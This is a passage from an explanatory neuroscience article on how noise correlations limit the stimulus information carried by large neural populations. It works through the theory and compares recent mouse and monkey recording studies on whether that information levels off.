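| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.141° |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.105° |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.100° |

With 100 neurons, the shared error costs only 9% of the information, which an experimenter could easily miss. With 10,000 it costs 91%.

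The correlations that limit information are tiny. If each neuron has a noise variance of 1 and the other noise is independent, a neuron with 0.1 units of information has a slope of about 0.32 per degree, either positive or negative. The shared error then adds a covariance of size 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to each pair, and the correlation is almost the same size. The correlation is positive if the two slopes have the same sign and negative otherwise. Measuring one such correlation with a standard error as small as the correlation would take about a million trials.

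Much larger correlations can be harmless. Suppose half the slopes are positive and half negative, as they might be for neurons that prefer directions on either side of the stimulus. The next table shows the effect of adding a uniform correlation of 0.1, the shared error, or both.

| Correlations besides private noise | Average pairwise correlation | Information from 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
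| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| Uniform, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,111 |
| Differential, ±0.001 | about 0 | 91 |
| Both | about 0.1 | 92 |

When a population has both uniform and differential correlations, removing the uniform correlation lowers the average correlation to about zero but leaves the information almost unchanged. Removing the differential correlations raises the information twelvefold, with barely any effect on the average. Average correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much information a population carries. Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed analytically and in simulations that weakening the positive correlations between similarly tuned neurons does not necessarily increase information, although neuroscientists had often assumed it would.

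They also expected larger, harmless correlations to mask the differential ones, which would be hard to find by examining individual pairs of neurons. But the small correlations add up along f′. In the example without uniform correlations, the noise variance in that direction is 1 + 0.001N, which is 1.1 for 100 neurons and 11 for 10,000. Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that relatively simple decoders can detect the effect on information even when the correlations are hard to see.

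A decoder's performance can also level off because its weights are poor, even while the information keeps growing as neurons are added. In the previous section's population with varied signals and a uniform correlation of 0.1, the best readout of 10,000 neurons has a squared d′ of 1,010. A readout that uses δ as its weights never gets above 11.9, however many neurons it includes, because it picks up the shared noise that the best readout cancels. To show that correlations limit information, an experimenter has to rule out poor weights as the cause of the plateau.

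### Noise inherited from the input

Noise automatically matches the signal this closely when a large population gets its signal from a smaller or noisier one. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* argues that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal. If the input encodes an angle 0.1 degrees too large, every neuron that relies on it responds to the same wrong angle.

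The argument also holds when the input is a population of neurons rather than a single estimate of the angle. If the input neurons have slopes g′ and noise covariance C, their linear Fisher information is I_in = g′ᵀC⁻¹g′. A larger layer takes weighted sums of their responses, with weight matrix W. Its slopes are f′ = Wg′, and the noise it inherits has covariance WCWᵀ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C is always the sum of g′g′ᵀ/I_in and another valid covariance matrix. The weights turn the first term into f′f′ᵀ/I_in. The larger layer therefore has differential correlations with ε at least 1/I_in, whatever the weights are. If 100 input neurons carry 100 units of information, a layer of ten million neurons that takes weighted sums of their responses can't carry more than 100 units.

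This follows from a more general rule that a processing stage cannot have more information about the stimulus than it receives. The rule covers all the information in the responses, including what only a nonlinear decoder could extract. Linear information can still increase from one stage to the next, as in the earlier example of faces, because nonlinear processing can make information easier for a linear decoder to extract. Later layers of a language model may likewise make a property of the text easier for a linear probe to read.

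Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015), in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations*, applied the idea to a model network in which neurons of the primary visual cortex (V1) extract orientation from a noisy image. They found that information levels off in a large population even when the network computes optimally on such an input, and that the resulting noise correlations match many experimental observations. The model accounted for the accuracy of behaviour without assuming that the brain encodes or decodes badly or generates its own noise. A ceiling on information in the cortex is therefore not evidence of bad wiring. Poor connections and internal fluctuations can lower the ceiling in similar ways, but the paper found that they affect the correlations differently, which experimenters could use to tell them apart.

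Limited input also constrains codes that use variances and covariances, like the one Shamir and Sompolinsky studied. In some theories, the information in such codes keeps growing as the population grows. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* objects that these theories treat a large cortical population in isolation from the smaller sensory population that would supply its input. Once the model includes that smaller population, the larger one becomes highly redundant.

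The input guarantees a ceiling on information, but that ceiling may be too high to matter. At 0.1 units per neuron, a population whose input carries a million units would need ten million neurons to reach half its ceiling.

### Shared changes in gain

Some of the strongest shared fluctuations in the cortex need not limit information. A neuron's gain is a factor that multiplies its response, and the gain of a whole population can rise and fall together, for instance as an animal becomes more or less alert. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* found that two population-wide factors, one added to the responses and one multiplying them, could summarise much of the trial-to-trial variability in recordings from V1. The multiplying factor contributed most to the pattern of pairwise correlations.

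Suppose the gain has a mean of 1 and a variance of τ², and that for a fixed gain the neurons' spike counts are independent, each with a variance equal to its mean. The covariance between neurons i and j is then τ²fᵢfⱼ, where fᵢ and fⱼ are their average spike counts. If the gain has a standard deviation of 10%, two neurons that average 20 spikes have a noise correlation of 0.17, and two that average 5 spikes have a noise correlation of 0.05. Neurons with similar tuning tend to respond strongly to the same stimuli, so they tend to have stronger noise correlations. A correlation of 0.17 is more than 150 times as large as the one that imposed a ceiling in the earlier example.

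This noise lies along f, the vector of average responses, and not along its slope f′. The Sherman–Morrison identity shows how much linear information it removes:

loss = τ²F′² / (1 + τ²F),

where F is the average total spike count of the population and F′ is its change per unit of stimulus. However large the gain fluctuations become, the loss never exceeds F′²/F. That is the information a decoder could get from the total spike count alone if the gain were constant. When the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly around a circle, turning the stimulus barely changes the total count, and the loss is close to zero. The decoder can still use the pattern of which neurons fire more than others, because a change in gain leaves that pattern intact.

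A change in gain puts a ceiling on information about a stimulus if changing the stimulus multiplies every neuron's average response by the same factor. If raising a pattern's contrast did this, a decoder could not distinguish higher contrast from higher gain. The same noise would barely affect information about direction, so whether a correlation limits information depends on which variable is being decoded.

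Gain changes can also limit information about direction if they affect neurons selectively. Attending to one direction can strengthen the responses of neurons that prefer it and weaken those of neurons that prefer the opposite direction, which shifts the peak of the population's activity towards the attended direction. If the attended direction varies from trial to trial, the peak moves much as it would if the stimulus's direction had changed, and a decoder without information about attention can't correct for this.

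### How closely the noise must follow the signal

In the example with a ceiling of 100, the shared noise lies exactly along f′. Suppose it has the same variance but points 5 degrees away from f′ in the space of responses. Only 0.8% of the squared length of f′ is now perpendicular to the noise. With 10,000 neurons, the information is 98 instead of 91, so the population still appears to be near its ceiling. But with a million neurons it is 859, because the perpendicular part of f′ keeps growing as neurons are added. For a ceiling to exist here, the angle between f′ and the noise must shrink as the population grows.

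Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) worked out the general condition for a ceiling on information when neurons are sampled at random from a fixed larger population, in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. As the sample size N increases, the squared length of f′ and the total noise variance both grow in proportion to N. No noise mode's variance can grow faster than that, because it would eventually exceed the total. A mode whose variance grows in proportion to N contributes limited information, because its variance grows as fast as the signal.

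Noise in the quieter modes grows more slowly, so if even a small fixed share of the signal lies along them, information grows without limit. A ceiling therefore requires that share to fall towards zero quickly enough to offset the growing ratio of signal to noise. If noise grows in proportion to N in infinitely many modes, the contributions of those modes must also add up to a finite total. Showing that the largest modes point roughly along the signal therefore does not establish a ceiling.

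The condition becomes simpler if the noise follows two power laws. The exponent of the first, α, describes how steeply variance falls from the largest noise mode to smaller ones. When α is positive, the variance of the i-th largest mode is roughly proportional to N/i^(1+α) among the leading modes. With α = 0.5, the fourth mode has an eighth of the variance of the first.

The second exponent, γ, describes how strongly the signal is concentrated in noisy modes. Each mode's share of the squared length of f′ is proportional to its variance raised to the power γ. When γ is 0, the signal is spread evenly over the modes. When γ is 2, a mode with twice the variance of another has four times the share.

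A mode's contribution to the information is its squared signal divided by its variance. For γ above 1, combining the two power laws makes the contribution of the i-th mode proportional to

1 / i^((1+α)(γ−1)),

which no longer depends on N. Adding neurons adds more modes to the sum. The sum stays finite only if its terms shrink faster than 1/i, which requires (1 + α)(γ − 1) to be greater than 1. The critical value of γ is therefore

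γc = (2 + α) / (1 + α).

Information levels off when γ is above γc. At γc it grows with the logarithm of N, between 1 and γc it grows as a power of N, and at γ = 1 it grows in proportion to N. With α = 0.5, γc is 1.67, so there is a ceiling at γ = 2, but at γ = 1.4 a population ten times as large carries about 2.5 times as much information. If α is zero, even the largest modes grow more slowly than N, and there is no ceiling for any γ.

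Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ to be below γc in mouse V1, so their theory predicts that noise correlations put no ceiling on information there. The prediction assumes that the observed power laws hold for populations of any size. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out two limits, the information the retina supplies and the number of neurons in the brain. Power laws that hold across thousands of neurons could therefore break down in a larger population as its information approaches the limit set by its input.

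### Why every such ceiling has the same form

Moosavi and colleagues proved that only differential correlations limit information, for any noise covariance, provided that the populations are samples of different sizes from one fixed population. They note that the original proof covered only particular kinds of noise covariance.

Their proof begins with what happens when one neuron joins a sample. From the correlations, we can find the weights that best predict the new neuron's noise from the noise of the others. Applying those weights to the others' slopes gives a predicted slope, b, for the new neuron. If its actual slope is f′ₙₑw, the new total is

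I_(N+1) = I_N + (f′ₙₑw − b)² / ω,

where ω is the part of the new neuron's noise variance that the other neurons can't predict. The neuron adds nothing if its slope equals the predicted one. This is why, in the pair with signals (4, 2) and equal variances, neuron 2 was useless at a correlation of 0.5, since the predicted signal was 0.5 × 4 = 2. A neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus at all can still add information if its noise is correlated with that of neurons that do. Replacing neuron 2 with an unresponsive neuron that has a correlation of 0.8 with neuron 1 would raise squared d′ from 6.4 for neuron 1 alone to 17.8.

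Since the added term can't be negative, information never falls as the sample grows. If it rises towards a ceiling I∞ but stays below it in every finite sample, we can set ε = 1/I∞ and subtract ε f′f′ᵀ from the sample's noise covariance. The remainder, Σ₀, is a valid covariance matrix because I_N is below I∞, which makes εI_N less than 1. The information under Σ₀ satisfies 1/I₀ = 1/I_N − 1/I∞, so I₀ grows without limit as I_N approaches I∞. The original covariance therefore has exactly the form Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ.

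The proof applies whatever causes the ceiling, so an experimenter who establishes that information levels off doesn't need to search separately for differential correlations. The proof may not hold if the population itself grows, for instance because new neurons are born, since the correlations among the existing neurons can then change too. Information may fall towards its limit from above, and Moosavi and colleagues show that differential correlations can be absent when it does.

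## Does information level off in real brains?

Experimenters can't record every neuron in a visual area, so they record as many as they can, decode the stimulus from random subsets of different sizes, and plot information against the number of neurons to see whether it levels off. Small recordings are of little use for this because the shared error that limits a large population barely affects a small one. Much larger recordings have become available since 2020, but some analyses find that information levels off and others find that it keeps growing, sometimes from the same data.

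The recordings from mouse visual cortex all used two-photon calcium imaging. The neurons contain a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. A laser microscope films thousands of these neurons through a glass window in the skull. Brightness is a noisy and indirect measure of spiking, but no other method records so many neighbouring neurons on the same trial.

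### Recordings that point to a ceiling

For *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (2020), Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues built a microscope with 16 laser beams and recorded 1,031 to 2,191 cells in each of five awake mice. The mice watched drifting striped patterns, called gratings, for two seconds at a time. Each grating was tilted 30 degrees to one side of vertical or the other. Because running changes visual responses, the researchers kept only trials in which the mouse was almost still, leaving 217 to 332 trials per grating.

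The average noise correlation was 0.06. Individual correlations were hard to measure, because shuffling the trials still left about half the original variance in their values. There were also five to ten times as many cells as trials, so the covariance matrix had no inverse. Rumyantsev and colleagues therefore reduced each population to five weighted sums of its cells' activity. They chose the sums with partial least squares, which finds combinations that vary closely with the stimulus. Keeping more than five made the two gratings harder to tell apart.

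In the shuffled data, squared d′ grew in proportion to the number of cells. In the real data it fell further and further below that line, and the paper describes a plateau above about 1,000 cells. "Plateau" is a strong word for the paper's fitted curve, which on average reaches half its ceiling at about 530 cells, 66% at 1,000 and 79% at 2,000. Reaching 95% would take about 10,000 cells, several times the number recorded in the experiment.

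The largest noise mode had about ten times the variance of any other, but it was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the average responses to the two gratings, so it barely made them harder to tell apart. That difference lay mainly along the third-largest mode and, to a lesser extent in some mice, along the second. The variance of these smaller modes grew in proportion to the number of cells, which is necessary for them to limit information.

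A decoder that ignored the correlations did nearly as well as the best linear decoder. This is expected when δ lies along a single noise mode, because the weights Σ⁻¹δ then point in the same direction as δ, and knowing the covariance doesn't help.

Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues (2020) studied a different species and brain area in *Information-Limiting Correlations in Large Neural Populations*. They recorded more than 500 neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex of macaques while the animals moved their eyes left or right. The average noise correlation was only about 0.001, yet information about the direction of movement grew much more slowly than the number of neurons.

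Kafashan and colleagues recorded fewer neurons, 273 to 386 per session in mouse V1, but showed each stimulus at least as many times as there were neurons, so they could use the bias-corrected formula for information without first discarding any dimensions. Their mice watched faint gratings drift in eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Across 16 sessions in four mice, shuffling the trials raised the information in the population, so the correlations reduced information overall.

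They looked for a ceiling by fitting two models to the information that each additional neuron contributed. In one model, every neuron adds the same amount on average. In the other, information approaches a ceiling, I∞, according to the earlier formula 1/I = 1/I₀ + 1/I∞, with I₀ proportional to the number of neurons, N. The model with a ceiling fitted better for almost every session and pair of directions, but the model without one fitted better after shuffling. They also plotted 1/I against 1/N and got a straight line that meets the vertical axis above zero, as expected for a population with a ceiling.

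From these fits, Kafashan and colleagues predicted that tens of thousands of neurons carry 95% of the information about direction. Their conservative estimate was 48,000, in an area that contains between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons. The headline figure of 1,000 from Rumyantsev and colleagues is much lower partly because it uses a different criterion. At 95%, their curve gives 10,000.

The prediction extends far beyond the data. The largest recorded population had 386 neurons. If it takes 48,000 neurons to reach 95% of the information ceiling, the same equation implies that 386 neurons reach 13% of it. If it takes 20,000, they reach 27%. The rest of the curve is extrapolated from a fairly slight bend in the measured part. Kafashan and colleagues acknowledge that information could, in principle, start to grow linearly again in larger populations, though they consider this unlikely.

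### Twenty thousand neurons and no plateau

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and typically about 20,000. In one experiment, they showed still gratings at random angles around the whole circle, with about ten trials per degree. In another, they ran about 4,000 trials between 43 and 47 degrees, and a linear decoder classified each grating as above or below 45 degrees. The decoder's threshold, the distance from the boundary at which it was right 75% of the time, was 0.35 degrees. In visual areas beyond V1, the threshold was 0.37 degrees. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.35 degrees corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 degrees.

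The thresholds kept falling as the decoder used more neurons and training trials. A fitted curve suggested that they would eventually level off at about 0.1 degrees, but they had not done so in the data.

In these recordings, a decoder that treated the neurons as independent had a median error of more than 2 degrees for gratings at angles around the whole circle. A linear decoder that could use the correlations reduced the error to about 1 degree. Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the project, said in Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021) that he suspected other studies had reached different conclusions because they recorded fewer neurons.

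The data are public, and other groups soon tested their own methods on them. Rumyantsev and colleagues had already analysed an early release with a regularised decoder, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, and reported that d′ did level off. In 2026, two more papers reanalysed the same recordings with new methods.

### Splitting the population in half

Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, avoid extrapolating from a growth curve. They divide the recorded neurons at random into two halves, train a decoder on each, and compare the two decoders' errors on the same trials. Suppose the first decoder is wrong by η + e₁ and the second by η + e₂. Here η is the shared error, as before, while e₁ and e₂ come from noise that averages out with more neurons. If these three errors are independent of one another, then

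Cov(η + e₁, η + e₂) = Var(η) = ε,

and the ceiling on information is 1/ε. Uncorrelated errors mean that there is no ceiling, however badly each half performs by itself.

Le and Wei first tried the method on simulated neurons. When the whole population's gain went up and down, the neurons were strongly correlated but the decoders' errors were not, and the method correctly found no limiting noise. When the simulation added a shared error of 5 degrees to the stimulus, the method recovered it. They also adapted the method to choices between two stimuli. In simulations with 500 trials per stimulus, the dimension-reduction method that Rumyantsev and colleagues used underestimated the ceiling when the true ceiling was high, and the extrapolation method of Kafashan and colleagues gave unstable estimates.

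In the recordings with gratings from the whole circle, the standard deviation of the limiting noise was 0.82 degrees. A tenth of the neurons gave an estimate of about 1 degree, and adding more changed it little. For the gratings between 43 and 47 degrees, the standard deviation was 0.26 degrees, though the estimate drifted slightly downward beyond 5,000 neurons. Le and Wei conclude that V1 has a small but real amount of limiting noise.

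Limiting noise was much greater in head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way and act as an internal compass. Recordings of 100 to 200 such cells in freely moving mice gave limiting noise of 8.15 degrees, with similar values from session to session. Standard models predict this. They describe the compass as a ring of neurons with a single bump of activity. Noise moves the whole bump around the ring, producing the same activity as a different heading would.

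For the prefrontal recordings of Bartolo and colleagues, the method gave estimated ceilings on d′ between 10.2 and 13.5, while a decoder of all the recorded neurons reached about 7. The recorded populations therefore carried between a quarter and a half of the estimated maximum squared d′. The ceiling was almost as high for a 40-millisecond window as for a 300-millisecond one. The limiting noise apparently stays much the same throughout a trial, so a decoder with enough neurons gains little from a longer window.

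The journal eLife published *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* with three reviews. The reviewers liked the idea but asked for more evidence that it is robust. One noted that e₁ and e₂ may not be independent, because a harmless fluctuation that affects all the neurons may average out only in very large populations, and in smaller ones both decoders would pick it up. The same reviewer objected that both decoders are trained on the same trials. If the mouse were by chance more alert on the training trials with one stimulus, both decoders would fit their weights to that coincidence and later make similar mistakes. Either problem would make the limiting noise look larger than it is.

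Some evidence suggests that too few trials inflate the estimate. When Le and Wei reduced the number of trials with gratings between 43 and 47 degrees to match the density of the other experiment, their estimate rose from 0.26 to about 0.6 degrees. The neurons and stimuli were the same, so the true value can't have changed. Another reviewer asked whether the 0.82 degrees from the sparser experiment would also fall with more trials.

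The choice of decoder can cause a similar error, which adding neurons would not correct. The earlier population with varied signals and a uniform correlation of 0.1 has no ceiling. But if each half is read with δ as its weights, both readouts pick up the same shared fluctuation, and the covariance of their errors would wrongly indicate a ceiling of 11.9 on squared d′. Le and Wei decoded the angles of the gratings with a method that treats the neurons' noise as independent, so some of the 0.82 degrees may be noise that a better decoder could cancel. Stringer and colleagues had tried a similar split with independent decoders and found strongly correlated errors. This led them to build a decoder that used the correlations, which halved the error.

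### Extrapolating from the noise modes

Moosavi and colleagues used recordings from five mice, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons per mouse, in which the gratings were between 43 and 47 degrees. They split the trials into those above 45 degrees and those at or below it, with roughly 1,900 to 2,700 trials in each group. They measured the exponents of the two power laws in their theory, α for the noise spectrum and γ for the concentration of the signal in noisy modes.

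In the mouse presented in detail, α was 0.164, which makes the critical value of γ 1.859. The measured γ was 1.415, well below it. With these exponents, information grows roughly as N to the power 0.52, so ten times as many neurons carry 3.3 times as much information. γ was below the critical value in all five mice.

Estimates of small noise modes are biased when trials are limited, and Moosavi and colleagues developed a correction for this. The correction changed the exponents considerably but not the conclusion. The corrected γ averaged 1.26 across the five mice, with a standard deviation of 0.20, below the critical value of 1.91. When they rescaled each neuron's activity by its mean or standard deviation, variance fell more slowly across the modes, slowly enough that their theory predicts no ceiling on information, whatever the value of γ.

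Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, for which they had enough trials, and used the fitted exponents to calculate the information in larger populations. In simulations, the exponents correctly separated populations with a ceiling from those without one. But when the signal was highly concentrated in the noisy modes, the estimates moved towards the boundary between the two, and they advise caution in such cases.

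### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between the early V1 results and the later ones comes from the number of neurons. Rumyantsev and colleagues showed a second group of five mice gratings 12 degrees apart and estimated a ceiling on d′ of about 2.5, which corresponds to limiting noise of about 5 degrees. The total error in the recordings of Stringer and colleagues was only about 0.5 degrees. When Le and Wei cut the Stringer recordings down to about 1,000 neurons and applied a standard decoder, the error was about 4 degrees, close to the earlier estimate. With all the neurons, the same type of decoder reached about 2 degrees, which means about four times as much information. The curve that Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted allows information to grow by only about half beyond 1,000 cells. The stimuli and mice were different, but this is strong evidence that information in mouse V1 does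 not generally level off near 1,000 cells.

The shortage of trials is harder to overcome. Kafashan and colleagues note that estimating noise correlations precisely takes about as many repeats of a stimulus as there are neurons. No experiment can show a mouse the same grating 20,000 times in one session. Researchers with more neurons than trials must either discard the low-variance noise modes, which they can't measure well, or make an assumption about them.

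Discarding the quiet directions can create a plateau. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the dimension-reduction method of Rumyantsev and colleagues to simulated populations whose information had no ceiling, the information still appeared to level off. They make a similar objection to regularised decoders, which give little weight to quiet directions. That objection would apply to the regularised analysis in which Rumyantsev and colleagues found a plateau in the public data. Neglecting the quiet directions may also explain why ignoring correlations hurt decoding only a little in one study and a lot in the other, since a decoder that accounts for covariance gains its advantage mostly from those directions.

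Kafashan and colleagues could measure all the modes in their recordings, and they found a great deal of information in the modes with little noise. The noisiest modes, which together accounted for 90% of the noise variance, contained only 59% of the information. Recovering 90% of the information took 87% of all the modes. Rumyantsev and colleagues used partial least squares, which selects dimensions by their relation to the stimulus. This is better than selecting them by variance alone, but it still tends to miss directions where both the signal and the noise are small.

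Extrapolation adds uncertainty, because a curve that levels off can fit data from a population whose information keeps growing. In the table, the population's information grows without limit, as N to the power 0.517, where N is the number of neurons. The last column gives a curve that levels off, chosen to match the population's information at 500 and 2,000 neurons. Information is given relative to what 1,000 neurons carry in this population.

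| Neurons | Growth without limit | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 20,000 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 500,000 | 25 | 2.2 |

Between 500 and 2,000 neurons, the two curves differ by at most about 6%, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred trials, but at 500,000 they differ by a factor of eleven. Moosavi and colleagues conclude that even an excellent fit to a levelling curve can't establish a ceiling. Their power laws call for the same caution, because a small amount of limiting noise would barely change them at the sizes measured. For example, limiting noise of 0.26 degrees would put the ceiling at about 15 units of information per squared degree. The decoder of some 20,000 neurons, with its error of 0.5 degrees, extracted about 4 units. A tenth as many neurons would provide less, so a ceiling of 15 would hardly bend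 the curve at that size.

The choice of stimuli also affects the estimates. Comparing experiments requires dividing squared d′ by the squared difference in angle. Once two gratings are far enough apart to excite mostly different neurons, separating them further adds little to δ but still increases the divisor. Coarse comparisons can therefore understate precision. In the study by Rumyantsev and colleagues, gratings 60 degrees apart gave squared d′ between 8.7 and 33.6, which converts to errors of 10 to 20 degrees. These errors are two to four times the limit the team estimated from gratings 12 degrees apart. Kafashan and colleagues also found that the estimated ceiling fell as the difference between directions increased.

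Kafashan and colleagues suggest another reason why Stringer and colleagues saw no plateau. Stringer's team recorded more neurons but scanned each one about 3 times a second, compared with 30 times in Kafashan's recordings, and slower scanning adds measurement noise. This noise is independent from neuron to neuron, so it reduces the information each one contributes and delays the levelling off. But it can't explain why the larger recordings were so much more precise, since extra noise never adds information.

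The ceiling may also vary with what the animal is doing. Le and Wei estimated a limit of 0.82 degrees on decoding error for gratings from the whole circle, but Stringer and colleagues' decoder had a lower total error for gratings near 45 degrees, so 0.82 can't be the limit in both conditions. Repeating a narrow range of angles thousands of times may change how neurons respond to them. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (Liu, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) found that information-limiting correlations increased as the macaques learned to discriminate.

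### What the studies agree on

Noise correlations make these populations redundant. Shuffling the trials raised the information in V1 recordings by both Rumyantsev and colleagues and Kafashan and colleagues. Moosavi and colleagues, who reject a ceiling, also find that information grows much more slowly than it would with independent noise. Nobody disputes that the retina sets some limit, but researchers disagree about whether the cortex has enough neurons to approach that limit, and whether noise arising later in the brain imposes a lower one.

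Across the studies, the size of the correlations, or of the largest fluctuations, is also a poor guide to how much information a population carries. In prefrontal cortex, information grew strongly sublinearly even though the average correlation was only 0.001. In V1, the largest noise mode barely reduced the information in one set of recordings, and small modes carried much of the information in another. The studies differ on where the signal lies relative to the largest noise modes. Rumyantsev et al. found it nearly perpendicular to the largest mode, while Kafashan et al. and Moosavi et al. found most of it in the largest modes.

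The two analyses from 2026 make similar predictions for a real mouse, although their conclusions differ. If information kept growing as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, it would increase four- to sixfold between 20,000 neurons and the 283,000 to 655,500 in V1. The best decoder's error would fall from about 0.5 degrees to between 0.20 and 0.26 degrees. Le and Wei's estimate of the limit for the same stimuli is 0.26 degrees. The predictions would differ clearly only for a population larger than the mouse's visual cortex.

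## Does the brain use all the information an ideal decoder can find?

Stringer and colleagues' decoder estimated the angle of a grating from activity in a mouse's visual cortex with a threshold of 0.35 degrees. Mice have behavioural thresholds of around 30 degrees, almost 100 times as large. Information varies with the inverse square of the threshold, so mice behave as if they had roughly a ten-thousandth of the information the decoder found.

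A decoder shows what a population encodes, but the animal's behavior also depends on the readout, which is how later circuits turn that activity into a choice. Similarly, a probe can read information from a language model that the model doesn't use. A linear readout with weights other than the ideal Σ⁻¹δ gets only a fraction of the ideal squared d′. That fraction is the squared correlation between the two readouts' outputs while the stimulus is fixed. If the correlation is 0.5, the readout captures a quarter of the linear information.

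The gap in mice doesn't prove that their readout is bad. A mouse may not have fully learned the task, or its attention may wander. Later stages may also add noise.

### Shared fluctuations and monkeys' choices

Recording neurons while an animal makes decisions gives more direct evidence about the readout. In *Learning and attention reveal a general relationship between population activity and behavior*, Ni, Ruff and colleagues (2018) recorded from V4, an intermediate visual area, in two rhesus monkeys. Two striped patches flashed on and off until one changed orientation, and the monkey had to report the change. A cue indicated which patch was more likely to change, so the experimenters could measure the effect of attention within a session. They could also measure the effect of practice across many sessions.

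Attention and practice both improved the monkeys' performance and lowered the noise correlations in V4. Over the same period, the correlations stayed constant when the monkeys only looked at a fixed point. The relationship between lower correlations and better performance was the same for attention and practice, and it remained after the researchers removed the main effects of both. In V1, correlations did not vary with performance.

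Ni and colleagues then measured the V4 population's activity along its largest noise mode on single trials. They trained one decoder to tell whether the stimulus had changed and another to tell whether the monkey would detect the change. The choice decoder did as well with this mode alone as with all the data, but the stimulus decoder did much worse. V4 therefore contained stimulus information in other directions, while the activity that predicted the monkeys' choices lay almost entirely along the noisiest one. Ni and colleagues concluded that the monkeys were reading V4 suboptimally.

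Even the full recordings predicted choices only about 60% of the time. The link between activity and choice could also have other explanations, such as a change in alertness that shifts the whole V4 population and separately affects the decision. Activity from 60 to 95 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared predicted choices as well as activity from the next 35 milliseconds, which is evidence against feedback from a finished decision. But it doesn't rule out a state like alertness, which could be present before the stimulus appears.

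The task may also have favoured a crude readout. About 93% of the recorded units fired more strongly after the change, presumably because they had adapted to the old orientation. Adding up the responses would therefore detect many changes, but a chance rise in firing across the population would also look like a change.

### One decoder for many changes

Four years later, in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a reason why an animal might read its neurons this way. An ideal specialised decoder has weights chosen for one pair of stimuli, but outside the laboratory an animal rarely knows which change to expect. According to the general decoder hypothesis, the brain uses a single set of weights for any change, so noise that a specialised decoder would cancel lowers the animal's accuracy.

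The invented pair of neurons from the first section, with a noise correlation of 0.8, can illustrate this. Suppose one change shifts their average responses by (4, 2) and another shifts them by (2, 4). A decoder specialised for the first change uses the weights (2, −1) and has a squared d′ of 8, but the second change doesn't affect its average output. If one set of weights and one threshold must detect both changes equally well, the best choice is to add the two responses, which gives a squared d′ of 4 for each change. Lowering the noise correlation to 0.4 raises this to 5.1, but lowers the squared d′ of the best specialised decoder from 8 to 6.5.

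Ni and colleagues argue that the link should be especially close in real populations. Two V4 neurons may both prefer vertical lines and the colour red, so either feature could cause strong responses in both. A decoder that has to work for any stimulus must take all of this tuning into account. Noise correlations also depend on how similar two neurons' tuning is across all features, so a general decoder is likely to read noisy directions.

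To test the idea, they trained a specialised decoder to distinguish the starting orientation from the middle of five possible changes. They also estimated the weights that best predicted the monkey's responses, then measured how well those weights identified the stimulus. Attention greatly improved the performance of the monkey's weights but barely affected the specialised decoder. The monkey's weights also performed worse when average noise correlation was higher. The correlation between performance and average noise correlation was −0.38 in one animal and −0.30 in the other. For the specialised decoder, it was −0.07 and 0.13, neither statistically significant.

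No monkey could complete enough trials to train a decoder for every orientation, so the team simulated a network of V1 and V4 neurons. As average noise correlation rose in this network, a general decoder's performance fell about twice as steeply as a specialised one's. In a smaller test on the real recordings, the team trained decoders on one, two, three or four of the changes, and those trained on more changes predicted the monkeys' choices better.

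These results fit the hypothesis, but Ni and colleagues tested it only for orientation, not with a decoder that must also handle colour, size and everything else V4 neurons respond to. In their simulations, attention's effects on the two types of decoder also became more similar as the population grew. If the brain reads many thousands of V4 neurons, the decoder's generality alone may not explain why attention affects performance so much.

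### Correlations that help the readout

Recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice, a region that helps turn sensory evidence into decisions, suggest the opposite. The mice ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right depending on where a sound came from or which side had shown more visual cues. Noise correlations reduced the information about the stimulus. In the sound task, a decoder was right about 60% of the time, and shuffling the trials to remove the correlations raised its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Yet the correlations were higher when the mouse chose correctly than when it made a mistake.

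The proposed explanation is that the mice's readout depended on consistency. The researchers decoded the stimulus separately from two moments in the trial, or from two groups of neurons, and called the activity consistent when the two answers agreed. The mouse's choice was more likely to match the stimulus indicated by the whole population when the activity was consistent, whether that stimulus was correct or not. Correlations make agreement more common, and shuffling the sound-task data to remove them reduced the share of consistent trials by about 6 percentage points.

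A model fitted to the mice's choices predicted better performance with the real correlations than with shuffled activity, so the more effective readout outweighed the loss of information. Differences in running or in the strength of the stimulus information did not explain the effect of consistency. But nobody tested the predicted benefit by removing the correlations in mice doing the task, and in auditory cortex it was small.

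Koren, Lochmann and colleagues (2016), in *Noise correlations in V4 area correlate with behavioral performance*, also found higher correlations on correct trials. They recorded from V1 and V4 in monkeys that judged whether two successive images were the same or rotated. So even in V4, the relationship between correlations and performance differs between tasks.

One possible mechanism is that many neurons add up their inputs over only 5 to 10 milliseconds, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make the next neuron fire than the same number spread out over time. In another experiment, researchers activated chosen neurons in mice with light, and the mice reported the artificial activity more reliably when it was more synchronous. This shows that timing can affect behaviour, but detecting a burst of activity is simpler than telling two stimuli apart.

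### Protecting information from later noise

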